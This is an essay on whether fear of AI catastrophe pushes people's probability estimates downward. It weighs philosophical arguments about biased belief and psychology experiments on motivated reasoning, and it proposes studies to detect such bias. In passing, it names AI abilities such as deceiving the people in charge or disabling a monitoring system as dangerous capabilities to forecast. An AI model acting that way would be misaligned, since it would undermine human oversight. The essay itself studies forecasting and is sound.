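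Todd's own errors came from how he extrapolated trends. In March 2025, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he was hardly avoiding the idea. Yet that summer he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and by September it had reached 94%. He explains that he often set his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He also had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

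These forecasts were about abilities that few people fear, such as winning a medal in mathematics or answering questions about a long text, which is another reason to doubt that fear lowered them. If fear does lower forecasts of AI progress, it should lower them most for plainly dangerous abilities, such as hacking or deceiving the people in charge, and least for harmless abilities of similar difficulty. Researchers could check this using forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

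## Whether a motive discredits an estimate

A forecaster can have good reasons for saying 1% and still have settled on that figure because a higher one would frighten her. People who suspect this of low estimates often go further and conclude that the danger must be greater than the estimates suggest. Their argument has six steps:

1. The thought of an AI catastrophe distresses the person giving the estimate.
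2. Distress about an outcome motivates people to believe that it is unlikely.
3. This motive affects the probabilities people state, and not only what they say in general terms.
4. Nobody will check the figure against the outcome.
5. So some low figures are lower than the speaker's own evidence supports.
6. So we should adjust low figures upward.

### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 assumes distress, but many people who give low figures seem to feel none. Their calm may have produced the low figure, since a danger that arouses no feeling can seem small. Or the low figure may have produced the calm, either because they honestly think there is little to fear or because a defence has worked. A proponent of the argument can therefore attribute some calm to successful denial, but if distress is evidence of avoidance, calm must be evidence against it. Suppose 40% of people who minimize the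 danger show some distress, compared with 10% of people who are confident that the risk is low. Distress then favours avoidance by 40/10, or 4 to 1, while calm favours confidence by 90/60, or 1.5 to 1.

People can also think about AI catastrophe for years without fear. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, compared reactions in an online conversation with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients who work on AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years without really feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4, pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and cried every few days for about two months. If someone had asked him a year earlier to estimate the risk, he might have had no distress for a low estimate to relieve.

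Premise 2 is true of some people, but distress can also make people expect the worst, or make them avoid the subject without changing their estimates. Meindertsma himself lists three ways of coping with the danger: denying it, deciding that one would welcome being replaced by machines, and trying to prevent it. Only denial requires a low probability, since someone who has accepted the end of humanity could estimate its probability at 50% without distress.

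Premise 3 is doubtful because wishes affect numerical estimates much less than they affect yes-or-no predictions. The shift that Engelmann and colleagues measured in their shock experiment was far too small to turn 10% into 1%.

Premise 4 is true, but without a check people can err in either direction, so the lack of one can't explain why an estimate is low.

Even if each premise is often true, step 5 requires distress, a lowered belief and a lowered number in the same person. Suppose the thought of catastrophe distresses half of 1,000 people who say 1%. If half of those distressed respond by believing catastrophe less likely, and the change reaches the stated number in half of those cases, 125 people have given a figure lower than their own evidence supports. Step 5 is then true, because it is only about "some" people, but the other 875 have not given too low a figure for this reason.

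### How far to adjust, and in which direction

Suppose the evidence of those 125 people supports 10%, and the evidence of the other 875 really does support 1%. The average figure that the group's evidence supports is

0.125 × 10% + 0.875 × 1% ≈ 2.1%.

An outsider who relied on the group's answers should therefore use about 2.1% instead of 1%. A member of the group who knew these proportions but couldn't tell which kind of person she was would have a reason to do the same.

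Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) describes a similar predicament. You take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, find it overwhelming and buy your grandmother a dog. Then the experimenters write to say that they had shown half the participants subliminal cues that made the data look compelling. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky enough to see it, because the message gives you reason to doubt that very judgment. You should become less confident. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed at some time too, but they needn't become less confident, because they have no reason to think it likely.

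Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The message about pet therapy gives you such a reason, and it includes the chance that you were primed and the direction of the effect. Nobody can send a comparable message to people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, because the proportions in the example above are invented and fear pushes some people's estimates up. Vavova stresses that confidence may have to move up, down or not at all, because a person can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected her.

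Correcting an estimate for fear alone can move it further from what the evidence supports if other biases have pushed it the opposite way. *Comparative Bias*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, lists biases that could make someone think extinction risks are large and others that could make the same person think they are small. According to the post, people too rarely compare the sizes of opposing biases. Suppose a man's evidence supports 5%, but vivid stories about killer machines have added three percentage points and fear has removed two, so he says 6%. If he learns about the fear and corrects only for that, he will say 8%, which is further from 5% than his original estimate.

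His evidence may also be misleading. If he has read mostly exaggerated accounts, fear could lower his estimate to a figure closer to the truth than an unbiased reading would give. So step 6 doesn't follow from step 5. We would also have to know whose figures are too low, by how much, and that no other error offsets the effect of fear.

### Lewis's bank balance

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where the belief in it came from. In 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to a common form of it, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight on to explain how he came to be wrong. Lewis named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers that his father says so only because he is a man, and Bulver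 realizes that one can win arguments without refuting anybody.

Lewis's example is a bank balance. If he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank, anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying his psychology can't settle it. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, and then they may help explain the mistake once someone has found it.

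By this standard, Marcus's claim that nobody has explained how superintelligent machines would kill the entire species should be answered with that explanation, and whether the thought frightens him is irrelevant.

But anyone can check the sum behind a bank balance, and there is no such sum behind the probability of extinction. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains when the origin of a belief does matter. A belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Kahane calls such a process "off track" and counts self-interest, vanity and pessimism among the common off-track causes of belief. A doting mother's admiration, for example, isn't evidence of her son's merits, because she would admire whatever he did.

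His general form for a debunking argument has two premises. Applied to a woman who says 1%, they are:

- Fear explains her belief that the chance of catastrophe is 1%.
- Fear would have led her to a low figure whether or not the danger was small.

If both are true, her belief is unjustified, and she can't reasonably keep it once she knows this. The test is whether she would still have said 1% if her evidence had pointed to 20%.

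The causal premise is hard to establish because the off-track influence has to exclude any reliable one. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and this casts no doubt on relativity. One medical hypothesis is that a painful skin disease drew Karl Marx's attention to alienation, but that would not discredit his account of it. Similarly, a woman may first have looked for arguments against AI catastrophe because she was frightened. If the arguments she found are good, and she now puts the probability at 1% because of them, her belief can be justified despite how it began. This reasoning does not apply if fear also determined which arguments seemed good to her.

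Kahane is mainly concerned with moral intuitions, where people eventually run out of reasons to give. He thinks an intuition's origins matter most at that point, and people reach a similar point when they estimate the risk of extinction. Two people can agree about every argument and still say 1% and 10%, because they weigh the arguments differently and neither can show the other a calculation. If fear affects a careful person's estimate, it probably affects how they weigh the arguments. People can then only partly follow Lewis's advice to do the sum first.

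Kahane notes that a successful debunking argument can show only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false, and that it doesn't justify believing the opposite. Proof that fear alone produced the woman's 1% estimate would give us a reason to ignore it, but no reason to prefer 10%. The beliefs on both sides of a dispute can also have discreditable origins.

### Denial on one side, salesmanship on the other

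Each side in the argument over AI explains the other's view by its motives. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI attributes disbelief to denial, a dislike of thinking about death and the wish to feel special, among other causes. It suggests that critics who call AI safety a cult, or the warnings a marketing scheme, may themselves be frightened and find it easier to dismiss the messenger than to absorb the message. PauseAI first responds to these critics' claims, arguing, for example, that many of the scientists giving warnings have nothing to gain and that the companies said almost nothing about the dangers until May 2023. But it then concludes that the critics' explanations are compelling mainly because they are comforting.

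Critics attribute high estimates to general foreboding about the future, the pull of belonging to a group that shares it, or salesmanship. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology able to end civilization sounds as if it could easily handle your email. He considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but accepts that the risks can still be real. His claim is about the effect of the warnings, so even if he is right, Hubinger could be sincere and his estimate correct.

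A determined critic can make either kind of explanation fit almost anyone. Meindertsma notes that sceptics' arguments vary. Some think dangerous AI is far off, others that it will be safe by default, and others that nobody would build it if it were unsafe. He sees this variety as coping, but one would also expect a weak forecast to draw several independent objections. Ivanov describes himself as somewhat anxious and says he finds AI safety work a lot of fun, so a sceptic could explain his worry just as easily. Meindertsma and Ivanov concede that two sceptics discussing the delusions of worried people would probably find plenty.

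Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people predicting that AI will kill everyone, warned against answering an argument with an accusation of bias in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He had told an acquaintance that clever people are good at explaining away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of doing that, without pointing to a flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky calls such a reply a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against any claim.

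For the same reason, the diagnosis carries no information. If a critic would detect denial in 95% of the people who are minimizing the danger and in 95% of those who aren't, his diagnosis multiplies the odds that someone is minimizing by 95/95 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. A sign three times as common among people who are minimizing as among those who aren't would be evidence. In the group of 1,000, it would raise the chance that a particular person is minimizing from 12.5% to 30%, since odds of 1 to 7 would become 3 to 7. She would still more likely than not be giving an honest estimate.

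According to Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, a fair accusation of bias requires reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgments of this kind, that it applies to this person, and that nothing counteracts it. The accuser must also have looked properly for anything that might counteract it. If a man says Aksel played best at a school music contest, you can discount his opinion once you learn that he is Aksel's father. But you need to reconsider if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Long practice at forecasting might similarly protect a superforecaster's estimates from the influence of fear, at least partly.

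Ballantyne adds that a charge of bias can also count against the accuser if the same factor applies to him. This is a problem for anyone who dreads AI and attributes low estimates to dread. If fear distorts judgments about AI, that applies more obviously to Meindertsma, who wept for two months, than to a sceptic who seems untroubled. Meindertsma can reply that fear only lowers estimates, but the evidence doesn't support that.

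People are also poor judges of who is biased. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that most people see more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Even when researchers let participants read what other people said they were thinking, the participants still considered those people more biased than themselves. A reviewer of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) argues that if you can't give good reasons to think your opponent is biased, he seems to have as much reason to accuse you of bias as you have to accuse him.

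### Using the suspicion on oneself

Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, accepts claims of bias as informative when they supply a surprising fact, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the study showing that it works. Such claims are also more useful if someone can measure the bias or point to a less biased source, such as a laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer. Extinction has no obvious equivalent of that laboratory, because it would kill everyone and so everyone has a stake in it. Alexander also notes that having a stake can make people better informed as well as more biased. For example, an AI engineer with a career to protect may know more about the systems than a critic who has no such stake.

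Alexander thinks the most useful suspicions are the ones people have about themselves. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for the best communist books and arguments. Similarly, a woman who says 1% and finds the subject hard to think about could look for the best case for a higher figure. A man who says 50% could look for the best case against that figure if he suspects that he is bracing himself or that his friends would disapprove of a lower number. Neither has to change their figure just because they suspect a bias.

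Neither of them can settle the matter by introspection. Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot at high altitude, whose reasoning may feel clear to her even after lack of oxygen has impaired it. She needs an oxygen detector, which doesn't depend on her judgment, but people who suspect themselves of bias have nothing as good. Psychologists often advise them to argue against their first opinion, but the harder people try to think of opposing arguments, the surer they sometimes become that they were right.

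The argument from avoidance is also a reasonable hypothesis about groups. Fear could lower a profession's average estimate by a percentage point or two even if nobody could tell whose estimates had changed, and researchers could look for an effect of that size. The argument rarely justifies a conclusion about one person, even someone unusually frank. When Ivanov talked to his mother about the dangers of AI, she told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong. Her remark is good evidence that she had that wish, but it doesn't show what she would have believed without it.

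## How to tell avoidance from confident low expectation

To find out what someone would believe if she weren't hoping for a particular answer, researchers can try to weaken that hope and see whether her estimate changes. They can also look at how she checks evidence, what she chooses to read, and whether her figures are consistent with each other.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an observational equivalence problem that affects most of these methods. People often already believe what they want to believe, so their wishes and their earlier beliefs predict the same behaviour. If a woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% dismisses an alarming report about AI, she may be protecting herself from fear, or she may have good reasons to think the report is wrong. A useful test has to change her fear without changing her evidence,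 or find behaviour that her beliefs alone can't explain.

### Making the thought easier to bear

According to Claude Steele's 1988 self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and capable, and they resist information that threatens this image. If they can strengthen the image another way, such as by writing about a value they care about, they should have less need to resist. Writing an essay about friendship, for example, should therefore raise a defensively low estimate of AI risk but leave a confident one unchanged, because the essay contains no evidence about AI.

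Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, tested the idea on 60 women at Stanford University, using Liberman and Chaiken's article about caffeine and breast disease. After reading it, some of the women filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked highest out of five, and the rest filled in one about the value they had ranked lowest. They then rated how far they accepted the article's conclusions on a nine-point scale:

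| Questionnaire | Coffee drinkers | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked value | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| Highest-ranked value | 7.23 | 5.81 |

Coffee drinkers who were not affirmed resisted the article, as they had in earlier studies, but those who were affirmed accepted it more than the women who had nothing to fear from it. Affirmation may therefore do more than remove a bias, so we can't assume that an affirmed person's estimate is the one she would have reached without fear. The experiment also included only 28 coffee drinkers.

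In a second study, 61 sexually active students wrote about a value and then watched a video of young people with AIDS. Students who wrote about their most important value rated their own risk of HIV at 4.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others. Half of the first group bought condoms afterwards, compared with a quarter of the others. But the first group had already rated its risk higher in a survey before the experiment (3.16 versus 2.48), which accounts for about half of the later gap in ratings.

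Harris and Napper (2005), in *Self-affirmation and the biased processing of threatening health-risk information*, found a similar effect among young women whose drinking put them at higher risk of breast cancer. Those who affirmed themselves before reading a leaflet rated their risk higher and felt more fear while reading, and differences lasted up to a month. But they were no more likely than the other women to believe that alcohol causes breast cancer or to think the evidence was strong. A p(doom) is more like a belief about alcohol and cancer in general than a rating of one's own risk, so affirmation might leave it unchanged even if fear had lowered it.

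Affirmation also mainly addresses threats to self-image. It might raise the estimate of an engineer who, like Bengio, finds it painful to think that her work has done harm. A nurse who dreads dying but played no part in building AI has less of her self-image at stake, so her estimate could stay at 1% even if it is defensive. And if the engineer's estimate rose, she might have been protecting her pride or her career rather than avoiding the thought of extinction.

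It might work better to increase the nurse's sense of efficacy, her belief that she can do something about the danger. If Witte is right that people who feel helpless play threats down, giving her something useful to do should raise her estimate if it is defensive but not if it is confident, as long as she learns nothing new about the risk itself.

### Checking bad news twice

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. In the first, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to an account by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

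The next experiment concerned the participants' own health. Everyday Psych's *Facts* describes how Ditto and Lopez told people about an invented enzyme condition that would make them "relatively susceptible" to pancreatic disorders. Each participant then sat alone with a dish of saliva and a test strip, which was really yellow construction paper and never changed colour. Half had been told that an unchanged strip meant they were safe, and most of them dipped it once and waited for the researcher. The other half had been told that an unchanged strip meant they were at risk. They put it on their tongues, shook it, blew on it and dipped it again, in one case 12 times, and some took spare strips home. In the third experiment, as in the second, people who got unwelcome results thought of more things that might have spoiled the test and rated it as less accurate.

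A researcher could give low estimators two equally careful reports about AI, one alarming and one reassuring, and count their objections to each. More objections to the alarming report would not by itself show avoidance. Someone who confidently expects no catastrophe should also find more fault with that report, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* raises the same problem about patients who seek a second opinion after a dire diagnosis but not after good news. Dire diagnoses are usually rare, so the patients have a reason other than fear to doubt them.

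Ditto and Lopez partly avoided the problem by randomly assigning what an unchanged strip would mean, although a student who felt healthy still had some reason to doubt a bad result. Researchers can't randomly assign whether extinction would be bad, but they could add a third report that is just as surprising to the reader and not frightening, such as one predicting that AI will soon write most hit songs. The woman who says 1% should be equally critical of both surprising reports if she is only sceptical of surprises, but more critical of the one about catastrophe if she is avoiding something.

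Another possible test is to ask the person to judge a study's methods before she knows its result. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that did this with some participants and told others the result first. All of them had already said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Both their beliefs and their wishes influenced how they rated the study. This method only partly separates belief from wish, since a person may believe something because she wishes it were true.

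### Choosing what to read

Researchers could offer people who give low estimates a choice of two free five-minute articles, one making the best case for a high p(doom) and the other the best case for a low one. People who are avoiding the subject should choose the reassuring article, and some should give up a small payment to avoid reading the alarming one. Confident people have little reason to dread the alarming article and may even prefer it, because it is more likely to correct them if they are wrong.

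Some evidence from health research supports this way of telling the two apart. Sherman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Aspinwall and Brunhart in which people with more optimistic beliefs paid more attention to information about health threats. If their optimism had been a way to avoid bad news, they should have paid less.

A woman might refuse the alarming article because she has read a dozen like it, distrusts the writer or finds the subject boring. To rule out these explanations, researchers could combine the choice with an affirmation exercise. In a 1998 experiment by Reed and Aspinwall, people at risk who had done such an exercise turned more quickly to information confirming the risk. If affirming herself by writing about her family makes the woman willing to read an article on AI she would otherwise have refused, boredom can't have been her main reason. Researchers would still learn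 little about her probability estimate from her choice, because refusing evidence does not by itself lower an estimate.

### Comparing a figure with its steps

Someone who says 1% may give answers to more detailed questions that imply a different figure. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive this century, a 30% chance that it would then have goals in conflict with human survival, and a 20% chance that such a system would manage to kill everyone. Her answers imply

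0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3.6%.

If fear is keeping her overall figure down, she should be reluctant to raise it when an interviewer points out the gap. She might instead cut her 60% for the arrival of superintelligence to 17%, which makes the arithmetic work, without being able to say what she has learned that justifies the change. Someone who is confident that the risk is low should have figures that roughly agree from the start, or be willing to correct whichever one she thinks is less accurate.

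A person's overall estimate may be lower than her answers to the individual steps imply because many people are bad at multiplying probabilities, or because she uses "1%" to mean "very unlikely". The interviewer's choice of steps can also create this gap. Researchers should therefore ask for a similar breakdown of a harmless forecast, such as the chance that people will live on Mars by 2100. If her overall estimate is again lower than her steps imply, the gap is probably due to trouble with arithmetic rather than fear.

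Consistent figures don't rule out avoidance either. If fear made her doubt from the start that superintelligence would ever arrive, all her answers could agree and still be too low.

### Responding to good and bad news

The best-known evidence that people learn more readily from good news than from bad is a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues. They asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the rate was below their estimate than when it was above it. By analogy, someone avoiding the thought of an AI catastrophe should lower her p(doom) readily after reassuring news and hardly raise it after alarming news.

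In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues argued that this pattern can come from the design of the experiments. Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of people get a certain disease, and knows that her healthy habits halve her odds. She should put her own risk at 17.6%. Researchers running such an experiment then tell her that the true rate is 20%, which they count as bad news because it is higher than 17.6%. But she has learned that the disease is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate to 11.1%. If she does, the researchers would record her as ignoring bad news, even though she responded correctly to good news.

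Shah and colleagues analysed five experiments using several imperfect methods and found no sign of optimistic updating. Garrett and Sharot defended the original finding in 2017, and Hutmacher and colleagues consider the question unsettled. Another reanalysis, *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, found that people commonly change their estimates too little after any kind of news. Someone who gives a low probability of catastrophe and barely changes it after an alarming report may therefore be doing what most people do. To show avoidance, researchers would have to find that she changes her estimate more after an equally strong reassuring report.

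Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a better measure of the change than percentage points, which would make even-handed responses to evidence look uneven. Evidence that doubles the odds of a catastrophe should move someone from 10% to 18.2%, a rise of 8.2 points. Equally strong evidence in the other direction should move her from 10% to 5.3%, a fall of 4.7 points. In log-odds, the two changes are the same size.

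Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, found a way around most of these difficulties. He asked people questions with known answers, such as what share of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years, and had them choose a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the real answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants judged which source had sent it. Since they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more, so anyone who believed good news more readily was showing a bias.

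Over 1,500 people took part. On subjects such as infant mortality and deaths in war, they rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, which is practically no difference. But they trusted news 5.3 points more when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more when it meant they had done better than they expected on a task. The method could evidently detect bias, and wanting the world to be a good place for others didn't produce any. These results don't settle the question for AI, because extinction would also kill the person making the estimate, but they count against the idea that people generally disbelieve terrible news.

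Because nobody knows the true probability of extinction, researchers could adapt Thaler's method by asking people to guess the median estimate of a panel of experts. Someone avoiding the thought of catastrophe should trust a message that the experts' figure is lower than her guess more than a message that it is higher, while someone with a confident low expectation should trust both equally. But the confident person might also prefer the message that suits her politics, since American liberals now worry about extinction more than conservatives do. And someone who gives a lower guess than she really believes could seem biased toward the message "higher". If she guesses 1% but privately thinks there is a 70% chance that the experts said more, she should put the chance that this message is true at 70%.

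### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can't pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, but they can pay for accurate forecasts of what AI will be able to do within six months. People who give low estimates because they are avoiding frightening thoughts should mainly underestimate dangerous abilities, such as disabling a monitoring system. Those who expect slow progress should, if they are wrong, also underestimate harmless abilities of similar difficulty. Telling the two groups apart would take many such questions, because two abilities that look equally difficult in advance may turn out not to be.

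Offering a larger bonus for accuracy may not show whether people's low figures are defensive. Engelmann and colleagues found that bonuses reduced wishful thinking only when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. They also cite a 2012 study by Simmons and Massey in which football fans remained too optimistic about their own team even when offered up to $50 for accuracy. So a figure that stays at 1% when money is at stake could still be defensive, and if it rises, the person could simply have been careless the first time.

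*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people to predict each other's forecasts on questions that nobody will ever be able to score. The organizers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer she gets to the other group's median forecast. If she expects the other group to work hard and reach a sound answer, her best strategy is to do the same.

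In a randomized experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters paid in this way were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't held accountable. Karger and colleagues then used the method to rank 13 American policies by how many COVID-19 deaths each would prevent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for forecasts of existential risk.

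Asking a woman for her own figure and the one she expects from careful people with the same evidence could expose a gap between the two. If she says 1% but predicts that they will say 5%, she should be able to explain where they go wrong if she is confident in her figure, but may have no explanation if she is avoiding the thought. However, she may also predict 5% just because she has seen other people's published figures.

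Reciprocal scoring can't correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can win by all saying 500 million after serious research, but also by all saying zero without doing any. Karger and colleagues show that answers given without research no longer win once everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the research. But if fear lowered all three estimates, research would not help, and a forecaster who noticed the bias would earn more by matching it. They reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased. But forecasters earned those records on questions whose answers became known, and few of these can have been as frightening as extinction.

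### Saving and betting

What people do with their money may show whether they believe the probabilities they state. A man who says 1% in public but has stopped paying into his pension because he expects the world to end probably believes the chance is higher. His public figure would then suggest tact rather than defensive minimization. A woman whose fear has convinced her that the chance is 1% will save and bet just like someone who reached 1% by calm study.

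Even the gap between words and beliefs is hard to detect, since someone who believes 10% has nearly as much reason to save as someone who believes 1%. Bets have to work backwards, since nobody can collect on extinction: the sceptic pays now, and the worried person repays more later if everyone is still alive. Suppose the sceptic hands over $100, which could otherwise earn 5% a year and grow to about $163 in ten years. If he believes 1%, he should want at least

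$163 / 0.99 ≈ $165

in return. A worried person who believes 10% should be willing to repay up to $163 / 0.90 ≈ $181. The two could agree on any sum in between, but the range is so narrow that a small doubt about whether the other person will pay could prevent the bet. A sceptic who refuses may be a poor judge of interest rates, or a good judge of his opponent.

### Combining weak signs

Since each of these tests can mislead, a positive result should change our opinion of a person only moderately. Suppose that 20% of people with low estimates are avoidant, and that some test flags 60% of them and 25% of the rest. Of 1,000 low estimators, it flags 120 of the 200 avoidant people and 200 of the other 800. The chance that a flagged person is avoidant is therefore

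120 / (120 + 200) = 37.5%.

A second test that is equally good and independent of the first would flag 72 of those 120 avoidant people and 50 of the 200 others. Someone flagged by both tests therefore has a 72/122, or about 59%, chance of being avoidant. Avoidance is then the better guess, but a critic who accused everyone with two flags of it would be wrong in about two cases out of five.

However, the tests may not be independent. Someone who dislikes long documents may refuse the alarming article and also lose patience with an alarming report. If the second test flagged the same people as the first, the probability would stay at 37.5%. Combining methods with different weaknesses, such as an affirmation exercise and a set of paid forecasts, would make more sense.

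All these rates are invented. To measure them for AI, researchers would need people they already knew to be avoidant, and there is no independent way to identify such people. The methods are therefore better suited to testing whether fear lowers a group's estimates than to diagnosing its members.

### An experiment on p(doom)

Studies of AI forecasts have come close to some of these tests, but didn't try to isolate fear. The 2022 tournament's comparison of short-term forecasts resembles the test with paid questions, but didn't separate dangerous abilities from harmless ones. The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk were willing to read the arguments, though they could still have judged the alarming ones too harshly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel records how people change their forecasts, but doesn't match alarming news with equally strong reassuring news. Carlsmith checked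 whether his own figures were coherent. No published study appears to have tested whether self-affirmation or a sense of efficacy raises people's p(doom), or to have applied Thaler's method to it.

An experiment on efficacy would most directly test the idea that helplessness makes people play down the danger. Researchers could recruit people who had given a low p(doom) in a general survey weeks earlier and randomly assign them to two groups. Everyone would read the same page about AI risk and what ordinary citizens can do about it. One group would then write for five minutes about how they personally could take one of those steps and about a time when their efforts had made a difference. The other group would spend five minutes summarizing the page. Afterwards, everyone would estimate the probability of extinction from AI, in the same format. They would also make a forecast about AI that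 isn't frightening, such as whether it will compose a number-one song by 2030.

If low figures are defensive, the first group's p(doom) should be higher than the second group's, but the two groups' forecasts about the song should be similar. If the low figures are confident expectations, neither forecast should differ between the groups. If both forecasts are higher in the first group, the exercise has probably made people more willing to give high numbers in general.

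The exercise must not contain evidence about the risk. Suppose that feeling less helpless would raise a frightened person's estimate from 1% to 2%, but her group's text also reports that inspectors can now shut down dangerous AI systems. If this is a good reason to halve her estimate, she will end up back at 1%, and the researchers will miss her avoidance. They could just as easily mistake a confident person for an avoidant one. An urgent appeal to write to Congress implies that informed people consider the danger serious, so a confident person could reasonably raise her estimate after reading it. Both groups should therefore read the same text. The researchers should also ask afterwards how effective and how frightened people felt, because a null result would mean little if the exercise had not made anyone feel less helpless.

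The experiment would need a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people.

If the participants' p(doom) estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical estimate from 1% to about 1.5%.

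A few people could change much more than that average. If only 20% of the participants were avoidant and nobody else responded to the exercise, the avoidant participants would have to move by a full standard deviation, from 1% to about 7%, to produce an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If they moved half as far, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.
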